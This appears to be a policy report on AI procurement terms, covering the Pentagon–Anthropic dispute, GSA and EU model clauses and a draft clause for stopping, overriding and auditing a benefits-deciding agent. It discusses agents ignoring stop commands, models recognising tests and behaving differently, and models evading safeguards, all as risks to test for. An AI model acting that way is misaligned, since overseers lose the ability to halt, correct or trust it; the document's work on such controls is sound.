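OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. The published text allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes" and addresses surveillance and autonomous weapons mainly by referring to existing laws and policies, including Directive 3000.09. After public criticism, the two sides added a provision that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the Pentagon understands this to prohibit tracking people with commercially bought personal data. Axios' *Scoop*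 (2026) reported that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a further modification to use OpenAI's services.

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks for lawful operational use. The companies included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. The Pentagon released virtually no details of the terms, as the Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained in a July letter.

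The courts have divided over the designations. Anthropic challenged each one in a different court, because the second statute sends cases straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the first designation and the wider ban, as CBS News reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary".

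The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the second designation, and on September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The court found "ample support" for the label, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expected the full court to agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case.

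### Three meanings of control

Both sides said they wanted humans to control military AI, but they meant different things by human control. How to judge a model's refusal depends on which meaning is used.

| Meaning | What it asks | How a refusal counts |
|---|---|---|
| The government's control of the machine | Can an authorised person stop it, override it and find out what it did? | A failure if the system refuses to stop or to accept an override |
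| The supplier's control of the government's use | Can the company prevent uses it considers unsafe or wrong? | A safeguard, if the use is one the company meant to prevent |
| The government's freedom from supplier vetoes | Can the government make any lawful use without the company's permission? | A failure whenever the request was lawful |

In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts from the agency's staff. Anthropic then worked with the agency and other companies to allow suitable uses. A refusal that makes sense for an anonymous member of the public can be a fault when the user is a disease specialist doing official work, even if the model and the prompt are the same.

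The Pentagon and Anthropic disputed how much control the supplier should have over the government's use of Claude. By early 2026 the Pentagon already had almost complete technical freedom from Anthropic. According to Judge Lin's order, the limits on military use were purely contractual. Once Claude was running on the department's systems, Anthropic could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. This freedom from the supplier does not show whether the government can control the system itself, for example whether an operator can stop a Claude-based agent halfway through a task.

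The official case for the designation briefly raised the question of whether the government could control the model. In a four-page memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the department would be running a "black box" controlled by a hostile party. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If so, replacing Claude with another company's model would leave the department with the same technical problem.

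Suppose a supervisor at the benefits agency tells the agent to deny every claim from one district, and the agent declines because its supplier trained it not to discriminate. The refusal protects claimants if the order was unlawful. It also leaves the supervisor in control, provided that she can still switch the agent off and decide the claims herself. If the agent ignored her stop command and kept paying those claims, that would be a control failure, however good its reasons. An agency can therefore tolerate some refusals to act, as long as the agent always obeys a stop or an override and reports each refusal openly. This rule is less satisfactory where no person can take over in time, as in missile defence, so the contract there would need to specify in advance which requests the system may refuse.

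The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it riskier for a supplier to insist on its own limits. The statute covers manipulating a system to deny or disrupt its operation. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains that the majority required no hostile motive. The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling, and "deny" as declining to allow. Judge Karen Henderson objected in dissent that a supplier would become a supply chain risk simply by being willing and able to enforce contract restrictions the department thought unreasonable.

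A buyer that wants a model to refuse some requests can reduce this risk by requiring those refusals in the contract. A model that refuses a listed request then meets the government's requirements, and a test can check that it does. The supplier would still have no protection for limits that the government does not want.

### Whether contract remedies come too late

Tillipman's criticism extends beyond Anthropic's case to the present arrangement in general, which she calls "regulation by contract." She argues that it cannot replace public law, partly because a contract binds only those who sign it and partly because a supplier's remedies may come too late. If the Pentagon uses a model in a way that the supplier believes the contract forbids, the government decides in the moment what is lawful. Under an ordinary contract, the supplier normally has to keep working and seek relief afterwards,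 usually in money, and a decision may take months or years. Under an other transaction agreement, the supplier may not have even that process. It could terminate the agreement if it had negotiated the right to do so, but the disputed use would already have happened. Tillipman also cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

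She therefore thinks technical controls may give more protection than the contract's wording. OpenAI says that its models run only on its own cloud, that it has "full discretion" over software that monitors and blocks certain uses, and that its security-cleared staff stay involved. Such software can prevent a forbidden use rather than compensate someone after it happens. But the agreement also allows all lawful uses, and the public text does not settle which term takes precedence if the software blocks a lawful request. Hegseth's January memo suggests the Pentagon would expect the request to be allowed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

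The surveillance clause illustrates her point about wording. It forbids only intentional surveillance, so the parties could disagree about whether it covers a model that reveals facts about Americans while doing another task. Testers could check for this by giving the model a mixed set of foreign and American records, asking an ordinary intelligence question, and counting how many Americans it names.

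Washington Technology makes clear that contract terms have some value. Repeating a legal duty in a contract can give the supplier a claim for breach that it would otherwise lack. OpenAI's published text cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated January 25, 2023. Depending on unpublished wording, this could hold the Pentagon to that version even after it issues the revision the president has ordered. The Pentagon also went to great lengths to remove two sentences that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, which suggests that the Pentagon expected them to be binding.

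The Pentagon replies that laws and elected leaders should limit military force, and that a company should not be able to add limits of its own. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operational decisions. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. If an exception were needed during a missile attack, that call could lead to deaths. The January memo also argued that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning that models' behaviour does not fully match what people want.

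Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and no one disputes that Amodei told the department the company did not object to the one operation in question. But the underlying worry does not depend on how Anthropic behaved. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Khlaaf, who is not an ally of the Pentagon, also told The Intercept that she was worried about private companies making wartime decisions that are a state's responsibility.

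Government staff, however, can hold the stop command instead of the supplier. If they have tested it before accepting the system, they can stop the system at once, and no company gains a veto. The Pentagon could adopt such a test without giving up anything it demanded from Anthropic. The stop command would work in seconds, whereas contract remedies are equally slow for the Pentagon and its suppliers.

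The test would not address Anthropic's main concern, which was about uses that the government intends and considers lawful. An operator who wants to conduct surveillance has no reason to press the stop button. Only a limit that the operator cannot lift would prevent that use, and Tillipman thinks Congress and the courts should decide what the limit is.

### A Senate bill on models in use

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a narrower measure, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the bill would give the defence secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions.

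Those companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who stole the weights could copy the model. The companies would also have to report past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took unprompted autonomous actions. At least every 90 days, they would certify that the information was still accurate and complete. They would report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering them, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem was material.

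The bill mostly concerns the supplier's security and does not address whether the Pentagon may use a model for surveillance. It would still help the government control the model. A buyer that learned a model had ignored its limits at another customer's site could repeat its own stop test that week rather than wait for the next release. The 90-day certificate would also give the Pentagon a specific statement to rely on if a supplier had hidden a fault.

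Two details could weaken it. The seven-day limit starts only when a company discovers that a problem is material, so a company that is slow to reach that conclusion gains time. A safer rule would start the period when anyone at the company first records the behaviour. The $100 million threshold is also undefined. All four agreements of 2025 would qualify if it refers to an agreement's ceiling, but OpenAI's award, with a listed value of less than $2 million, might not if it refers to the money committed so far.

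## American and European model clauses for buying AI

An agency can base some of its AI control terms on model clauses that several governments have published. The closest to what the benefits agency needs are a clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which went through two drafts in 2026, and the European Union's model contractual clauses of 2025. GSA's drafts give the buyer stronger rights to test. The European clauses describe more exactly what staff must be able to do, and only they mention a stop button. None of these texts specifies how quickly a system must stop.

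| Term | GSA draft, March 2026 | GSA draft, June 2026 | EU model clauses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | A means of human oversight and intervention | Human oversight, mainly through tracing | Staff can disregard, override or reverse an output |
| Interruption | The buyer may suspend use | Apparently the same | A stop button or similar procedure |
| Logs | Tools for detailed records, and summaries of the system's steps | The same, plus supplier logs that leave out government data | Automatic logs while the system runs |
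| Testing rights | Automated tests at any time, with undisclosed benchmarks | The same, but the government discloses a test it relies on to terminate | Audits, with performance levels left to annexes |
| Model changes | Reasonable effort to offer 15 or 30 days with the new model | 30 days' notice of material changes | Supplier's duties continue after delivery |
| Failure | Suspension, and shutdown costs if the buyer terminates over bias | Shutdown costs capped, and due only after notice and a failure to fix | Supplier must correct the fault, and the main contract covers the rest |

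### What the White House requires of agencies

In April 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, issued one memorandum on how agencies use AI (M-25-21) and another on how they buy it (M-25-22).

The strictest rules in M-25-21 apply to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agent that decides benefit claims would almost certainly qualify. Before using such a system, an agency must run tests that reflect real conditions and assess the system's likely impact. It must also ensure human oversight and intervention suited to the use and, when practicable, an appropriate fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm.

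A fail-safe acts without a person, for example by holding all payments when the agent loses contact with the database of claimants. A stop command lets a person halt the agent when they notice a fault that the software hasn't detected. M-25-21 gives no test for either, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements with a written justification.

M-25-21 binds only agencies, so M-25-22 calls for contract terms that let agencies meet the high-impact rules and keep testing and monitoring the product after they buy it. Where practicable, the supplier should not have access to the data for an agency's independent tests. If the supplier of the benefits agent knew which 50 wrong denials the agency planned to plant in its override test, the supplier could make sure supervisors noticed those 50.

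The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, points out in its *Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) that M-25-22 also directs agencies to let suppliers do their own testing where appropriate. The two instructions are compatible if the supplier tests during development and the agency runs the final test. But both memoranda leave the thresholds to each agency, and GAO found that agencies had too few experts to set them.

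### The status of GSA's clause

GSA's clause matters more than most because agencies across the government order through GSA's contracts. The first draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered every contract for AI capabilities. Suppliers objected, and on June 17 GSA asked for comments on a narrower version in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The revision applied only when a large language model would process government data. It exempted models embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors, and models incidental to the purchase.

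On October 1, Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA had issued the clause as a deviation, which agencies could use immediately, before formal rulemaking. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the clause would take effect on October 19 and included some changes that industry groups had requested. Some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Formal rulemaking was still to come in late November. The clause is therefore in force in December 2026, but GSA could still change it.

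Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, says the issued version combines notice of model changes with access to the new model and tests that the buyer runs. GSA revised the text after the June comments, so an agency should check the current wording before relying on any paragraph of the drafts. The drafts are still useful to a buyer writing its own terms because they show what GSA wanted, what it gave up and why suppliers resisted.

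GSA dropped the March draft's licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and a rule that the system must not refuse work because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the June draft limited the licence to the work defined in the contract.

ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), written for smaller technology companies, warned that under the June draft's exemptions a very popular chatbot might escape the clause as a common commercial product, while a specialised model for health or finance would not. For controllability, it would be better to apply the clause based on what a system can do. A system that can send payments or change official records needs a stop function, whether or not it is popular or uses a language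 model.

### Oversight and records

The March draft requires the supplier to give the government a means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability". At minimum, the system must provide summaries of its intermediate steps and decisions, an explanation of which model handled each task, and the sources of any data it retrieved. These items all concern traceability. A supplier could provide all of them without giving a supervisor any way to change a decision, and could argue that a button for closing the chat window meets the requirement for intervention.

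Pullin and colleagues report that the June draft kept the oversight requirements. The clause's title changed from safeguarding AI systems to safeguarding data within them. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* suggests that the new title may have had little effect, because many provisions still control the system itself. But these provisions mostly control who may see and use the data, and do little to help a supervisor override a decision.

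Some speakers at GSA's listening session in July said that the summaries alone could give a false sense of security and that the government should see the model's full reasoning, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The Business Software Alliance wanted less disclosure. In written comments, it asked GSA to require only records good enough for the government to investigate, govern, secure and troubleshoot its own use, not models' internal reasoning or trade secrets.

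The two sides may disagree more than they need to about AI agents. An inspector who wants to know why a claimant received nothing needs to see which records the agent opened, what it sent to the bank, and who was logged in. A log of those actions reveals little about how the model works. A summary that says "checked income and denied claim" omits the most important fact, the income figure the agent found. The alliance's own standard would be reasonable if the contract required a test of it, such as asking an outsider to explain a set of staged errors from the logs.

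Another paragraph of the June draft could make that test impossible to pass. To protect privacy, it requires audit logs that track processing "without capturing or displaying actual Government Data". Prompts and outputs are government data, so these logs would show that the agent processed a claim at 10:42 but not what was in the claim. The draft also requires tools that let the government keep its own detailed records. The benefits agency should therefore have a complete log that only it can open and a separate log for the supplier's engineers that leaves out claimants' details.

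The agency also has to copy the complete log before the contract ends, because both drafts then require the supplier to delete all government data, which they define to include logs, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. Suppliers must preserve logs for at least 90 days after a security incident, but the drafts take their definition of an incident from a general law on information security, so an agent that ignored a stop command because of an ordinary software fault might not count. Speakers at the July session asked GSA to extend incident reporting to behaviour that a model initiates itself.

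### The right to run tests

The testing paragraph is the most useful part of GSA's drafts for a buyer. The government may run automated assessments at any time with its own benchmarks, and the supplier must provide tools for them. The assessments cover the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so the government would test what its staff use.

The March draft lets these assessments cover bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factors the government chooses, which could include stopping time. But the tools that suppliers provide might only send questions to a model and score its answers. A stop test has to start a batch of payments, give the stop command partway through, and check which payments reached the bank. The agency would also want to run most of these tests on a copy of the system, but GSA's drafts mention only the live system.

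Suppliers disliked the secrecy of the tests more than the testing itself. The June draft lets the government withhold its benchmarks and methods unless it uses the results to terminate a contract. ACT replied that companies would have to build products without knowing whether the products would pass, and would raise their prices to cover the risk. It asked for a general description of the tests at signing that the government could not change later. ACT accepted that agencies have a good reason to hide specific tests, since a company could otherwise build a model to pass them.

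ACT's proposal would also serve the buyer. A supplier cannot meet an acceptance criterion it has never seen, and an agency that kept its threshold secret would have trouble rejecting a product for missing it. The agency should disclose the property, the method and the pass mark, and hide only the test cases and their timing. The supplier would know, for instance, that supervisors must catch at least 48 of 50 planted errors, but not which claims contain them.

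Hiding the cases also partly addresses a problem raised at the July session, that models may detect a test and behave differently than in normal use. A model might still detect that the records look artificial. A stop function that works outside the model is much less affected by this problem because it doesn't rely on the model to comply.

The Business Software Alliance objected that many suppliers cannot currently provide tools for automated assessments. It also wanted advance notice, limits on how often the government tests, and public benchmarks in place of the government's own. Frequency limits would be reasonable for tests that slow a shared commercial service, but not for a short stop test after each software change.

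### Changes to the model

Under the March draft, a supplier has to make a reasonable effort to give the government access to a new model for at least 30 days before withdrawing the old one, or at least 15 days if the new model is a minor version. Fifteen days is plenty for 300 automated runs of a stop test but short for an override test, in which supervisors have to find planted errors during ordinary work.

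Zava recommends that private buyers copy this structure because it connects a promised right to something the buyer can test. But if the new model fails the agency's test on day 29, the March draft doesn't oblige the supplier to keep the old one running on day 31. The agency would need a separate right to stay on the old version until the new one passes, with an exception for urgent security repairs.

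The June draft requires 30 days' written notice of planned material changes, such as replacing a model. If the supplier discovers that a change has weakened safety guardrails or made the output less truthful, it must report the problem within seven days. An AI agent that decides 1,000 claims a day could process 7,000 more before the agency heard about the problem. Suppliers should immediately report changes that affect the ability to override or stop the system.

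ACT thought the June draft defined a material change far too broadly, as any modification that "could affect" trustworthiness, security or operational integrity. Modern software has many components, some of which change several times a day, and any change carries some risk. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, added in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that a supplier using another company's model often learns of changes only from published release notes.

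These are fair objections to a system that depends on notices. An official who received hundreds of notices a month would probably stop reading them. The benefits agency could ask for fewer notices and instead require the software to record its exact version in every log entry and run the stop test automatically whenever the version changes. The agency would then find out about a harmful change even if the supplier had not recognised it as material.

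### Whether suppliers can control the system

The Coalition's broadest objection was that many contractors neither own nor operate the model they supply. GSA's June draft accounts for this by separating four roles: the developer that trains the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that adapts it to a particular use, and the service provider that delivers the finished application. The main contractor must pass the relevant terms on to each company or get that company's signed statement that it has complied. The Coalition said that large AI companies will not negotiate their standard terms and do not issue such statements for individual contracts.

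The objection is strong for terms about training data or the model's general behaviour, but much weaker for terms about override and interruption. The company that turns a language model into a benefits agent writes the software that connects the model to the bank, and can put the stop function there. The Coalition itself asked GSA to limit oversight duties to the parts of a system that a contractor directly develops, configures or controls, and a stop function would usually be one of those parts. The main exception is an agent whose tasks run entirely on the developer's servers, where the contractor may be able to block payments but not halt the work behind them.

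Suppliers also won an exception for trade secrets. The March draft requires suppliers to provide existing commercial documents on matters such as how the system makes decisions and its known limitations. Under the June draft, they need not disclose proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

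The exception hardly affects a stop test, which measures what the system does without looking inside it. It could be a problem if the agency wants to confirm that the stop function is separate from the model, since the supplier might call the design a trade secret. The agency should list a confidential description of the stop function as a deliverable instead of relying on a general right to the supplier's existing documents.

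### After a failed test

Under the March draft, the government could suspend use of the system until the supplier had satisfactorily addressed performance problems. Comments at the July session suggest that the June draft kept this power. Suspension is a legal right to stop using the system, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will stop on command. The March draft also doesn't specify whether the government keeps paying during a suspension.

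The noncompliance paragraph of the March draft imposes a financial consequence only for bias. If the government terminates the contract because the system violates the "unbiased AI principles", the supplier owes the reasonable cost of taking the system out of service. The June draft softened this by requiring the government to first give specific written notice and explain the basis for its finding. The supplier pays only if it then fails to fix the problem, and the contracting officer caps the payment at a percentage of the contract's value.

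The Coalition complained that the draft left the percentage blank and set no minimum time for repairs, and it suggested 30 or 60 days. A minimum is sensible before the agency can terminate the contract, but the agency should not have to spend another 60 days using an agent it cannot stop. The contract should let the agency suspend use immediately and give the supplier the repair period before termination.

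The cap matters too. Suppose the benefits agent costs $10 million and the officer sets the cap at 2%, or $200,000. If the agency had to spend $150,000 a month on staff to approve payments by hand, the cap would cover about 40 days. The supplier could also argue that staffing isn't a cost of taking the system out of service.

Neither draft sets a penalty for failing a safety benchmark, so an agency that found a faulty stop function would have to rely on the rest of its contract for a remedy. If the rest of the contract did not require the system to stop, the agency could do little about the fault, even with good evidence from testing.

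### "Unbiased AI" in work statements

The US government already dictates how the commercial language models it buys must behave, although suppliers sometimes object that a buyer cannot do this. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, requires contract terms on these principles in every new solicitation or order for a language model. Agencies should also add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before exercising an option to extend.

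M-26-04 mostly requires documents. According to GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*, suppliers must provide at least an acceptable use policy, resources for users, a way for users to give feedback, and a card describing the model, system or data. Agencies may ask for more, including details of training and evaluations. The memorandum does not ban any particular model, according to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* gives its expiry date as December 11, 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise.

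Departments have since turned the principles into working instructions. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) set out required steps for its contracting staff in May. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates that John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, sent to acquisition leaders on October 20. One is a memo in which the office that needs the AI selects the transparency requirements, another tells bidders what documents to provide, and the third is contract language for the statement of work. Tenaglia called compliance with the White House directives mandatory but let buyers adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. OMB's guidance exempts national security systems, as Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes, so the terms may be optional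 for some of the Pentagon's purchases.

Whether an official could reject a model under these principles depends on which part is being tested. Truthfulness is the easiest to test. An agency could ask the model 1,000 factual questions with settled answers and set a maximum number of errors. GSA's June draft instead says the model "must be truthful", with no allowance for error, and the Coalition rightly replied that no current model can guarantee this. An error limit would be fairer to suppliers. It would also be more useful to buyers than the March draft, which required only commercial efforts towards the principles.

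Neutrality is harder to test, but part of it can be measured. Testers could write 400 pairs of requests that differ only in their political side, such as a speech for a bill and a speech against it. Suppose the model refused 24 requests from one side and 8 from the other, and never refused both requests in a pair. If it treated both sides alike, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Somebody would still have to decide which requests are true opposites, and the test would not detect a model that accepted every request but wrote better speeches for one side.

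The ban on intentionally building partisan judgments into a model is the hardest to test, because the same answer could come from a deliberate choice or an accident of the training data. ACT pointed out that every developer has to choose its training data deliberately. An agency could look for evidence of intent in a supplier's documents, but not in the model's output.

Vague terms also give officials a lot of discretion. The privacy group EPIC and its partners warned that an administration could use undefined terms to press developers into changing their models for political reasons, and asked GSA to remove the principles and keep the privacy protections. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the June draft, including the principles, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). A requirement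 that an agent halt within five seconds would be much harder to misuse this way, because the supplier can also time the agent.

The templates therefore set a helpful precedent, even though their subject is hard to test. An agency can already put a model's behaviour in the statement of work, require evidence of that behaviour in bids, and have the office that will use the system choose the requirements. It could use the same three documents to set requirements for override, interruption and logs.

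### The European model clauses

The European Union starts from a law, the AI Act of 2024, which sets duties for high-risk AI. This category includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Two of the Act's articles closely match the properties that make up controllability.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust a machine too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can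 trace situations in which it may have become dangerous or changed substantially. Other articles require suppliers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Enforcing these duties falls mostly to regulators, who may take a long time to act on one buyer's complaint. The model contractual clauses turn the duties into promises the supplier makes directly to the public buyer. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published the current version in March 2025, with a full set for high-risk systems and a lighter set for others. Under the full set, the supplier must build in logging and human oversight, including the ability to override and stop the system, and must keep the system compliant throughout the contract. The buyer can audit compliance, and the supplier must help the buyer explain individual decisions to the people affected.

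The contract matters more now that the AI Act's high-risk duties have been postponed. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A European benefits agency that signed the clauses today could demand a stop function about a year before the Act requires one.

The clauses leave the most important details to annexes that the parties fill in. The annexes describe the system's purpose, its data and documentation, the measures for human oversight, and the required levels of accuracy and robustness. If the agency leaves the oversight annex vague, it has a right to a stop button but no agreed time within which the system must stop. The supplier could also argue that a stop button would be disproportionate for a low-risk part of the job. The annex should state that the stop button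 is required and describe the safe state in which the system must stop, such as one with no payment half made.

The clauses also don't cover acceptance, payment or liability, because their drafters designed them to be attached to an ordinary contract that already does. This makes them easy to use in countries with different contract laws, but it leaves the supplier's promise of a stop function without an acceptance test unless the agency ties that promise to acceptance under the main contract. The main contract would have to make acceptance conditional on the system meeting the requirements in the oversight annex, and specify how much of the price the agency may withhold until then.

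There is little public evidence of how the clauses work in practice. The European clauses grew out of terms that Amsterdam developed for buying algorithms, so at least one large public buyer thought such terms were practical. But the European clauses are voluntary, and no published case appears to show a buyer using them to reject an AI system or make a supplier repair a stop function.

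## A draft clause for override, interruption and audit

The American and European model clauses leave the agency to set the time limit for stopping, the number of trials and the consequence of a failure. The draft below sets them for a benefits agent and covers all six parts of a verifiable requirement. Its figures are invented, and an agency's lawyers would have to fit the clause to the rest of the contract.

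### Illustrative clause

> (a) Scope. "Agent" means the software that decides claims under this contract, with its queued tasks and any helper agents it starts. "Outside action" means a payment instruction, a message to anyone outside the agency, or a change to an official record. "Version" means one exact combination of model, settings and control software.
>
> (b) Override. The Agent must hold every decision for at least one hour before payment or notice to the claimant. If an authorised official reverses the decision in that time, the reversal must take effect before any payment or notice goes out, and the Agent must not undo it.
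>
> (c) Interruption. The Agent must take no outside action more than two seconds after an authorised official gives the stop command. It must leave no payment half made and must stay stopped until an authorised official restarts it. The stop command must revoke the Agent's credentials and halt its processes without relying on the model.
>
> (d) Audit. The supplier must send the agency complete logs as the Agent works. From these logs alone, an independent reviewer must be able to reconstruct any decision, including its inputs, the Version, every action, and the person or program responsible for each.
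>
> (e) Tests. A team appointed by the agency, reporting to neither the programme office nor the supplier, tests the Version offered for acceptance. The Version passes if the team finds no late outside action in 2,995 stop trials, no payment or notice that contradicts a reversal in 2,995 override trials, and no failed reconstruction in 299 sampled decisions.
>
> (f) Failure. Any failure is a critical nonconformance. The supplier must explain the fault in writing and repair it before a full retest at the supplier's expense.
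>
> (g) Payment. Until a Version passes, the agency may use it only to prepare decisions that a clerk approves. The agency withholds 25% of the price until then, and permanently deducts the documented extra cost of the clerks' work.
>
> (h) Later Versions. Acceptance covers only the Version tested. The supplier must keep that Version running until a new one passes the same tests. If the model has not changed, 59 reconstructed decisions are enough. For an urgent security repair, the agency may allow up to seven days' use under paragraph (g) before the tests are complete.
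>
> (i) Hidden faults. If the Agent performs materially worse in use than in the tests, the supplier must correct it free of charge, even after acceptance. The supplier must disclose any evidence that the model recognises tests or behaves differently in them.

### Who runs the tests and what they measure

The draft assigns the tests to a team separate from the supplier because Boeing's control of the SBInet tests made it easy to pass a weakened version. The team could come from another agency's testing office or a private laboratory. It needs its own budget, since a programme office that pays for the tests can cut them short when money runs low. The team should keep its test cases from the supplier, as M-25-22 advises. After a failure, it should hand over a full recording of the trial so that the supplier can find the fault or dispute the result.

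The interruption term limits actions outside the system because testers can observe them without looking inside the model. A model that writes another paragraph after the stop command does no harm if nothing leaves the system. In each trial, the team runs a copy of the system with 200 open claims, several helper agents and a queue of payments, and gives the stop command at a random moment. A recorder between the agent and a simulated bank notes the time of every message. The trial fails if any message passes more than two seconds after the command, if a payment has no matching entry in the agency's ledger, or if the agent starts again when the team restores a broken network connection.

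The recorder has to time the command and the messages with the same clock. If the team took the message times from the agent's server and that server's clock was a second behind, a payment sent 2.5 seconds after the command would appear to meet the limit. Two seconds may also be too long. An agent that pays 50 claims a second in a nightly batch could send another 100 payments in that time, so the agency should base the limit on the fastest rate at which the agent can act.

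Overrides are riskiest at the end of the hour, when an official may reverse a decision just as the payment program reads the old one. Engineers can prevent this by making the program check and lock the decision in a single step, and testers should time many of their reversals for the last few seconds.

These trials show that a reversal works once an official makes it, but not whether officials notice wrong decisions. Testing that requires planted errors and real supervisors, and because people review decisions slowly, the tests are small. If supervisors catch 48 of 50 planted errors, the agency can be 95% confident only that they miss fewer than about 12%. A missed error could also be the fault of either the supplier's screens or the agency's training. The draft therefore doesn't make failure on this test an automatic ground for rejection, though the agency should still run it.

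The 25% withhold is much larger than the F-35's, but the permanent deduction probably still matters more. On a $10 million contract, waiting a year for the withheld money would cost the supplier about $150,000 in interest at 6%. A single month of the clerks' extra work might cost at least that much.

### How many clean trials are enough

The rule of thumb *p* ≈ 3/*n* is an approximation for 95% confidence. To find the exact number of clean trials *n* for any confidence level *C*, the agency requires that a system with failure rate *p* pass no more than a share 1 − *C* of the time:

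(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(1 − *C*). Because ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the smallest sufficient number of trials is

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

For 95% confidence and a failure rate of 1 in 100, the agency needs 299 trials (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07, rounded up).

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials at 95% confidence | Clean trials at 99% confidence | Machine time at 95%, with 30 seconds a trial |
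|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 10.4 days |

A 95% confidence level means that a system at or above the stated failure rate would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The chance that a passing system is good can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how many bad systems suppliers submit.

The right row depends on how often people use the function. If officials stop the agent 20 times a year, a failure rate of 1 in 100 means one failed stop every five years on average, and 1 in 1,000 means one every 50 years. Officials might reverse 2,500 decisions a year. At 1 in 100, about 25 of those reversals would fail, so the draft requires 2,995 override trials as well.

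The formula assumes that the trials are independent and run under the same conditions as real use. Suppose the agent cannot stop while it sends a file to the bank, which takes half an hour each night, or about 2% of the day. If the team runs all its trials in the afternoon, it will never find the fault. If it spreads 299 trials randomly over the whole day, its chance of finding the fault is better than 99%. The trials also need to cover month-end, when the workload is heaviest, and each should start from a fresh copy of the system so that one trial doesn't affect the next.

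### The supplier's risk

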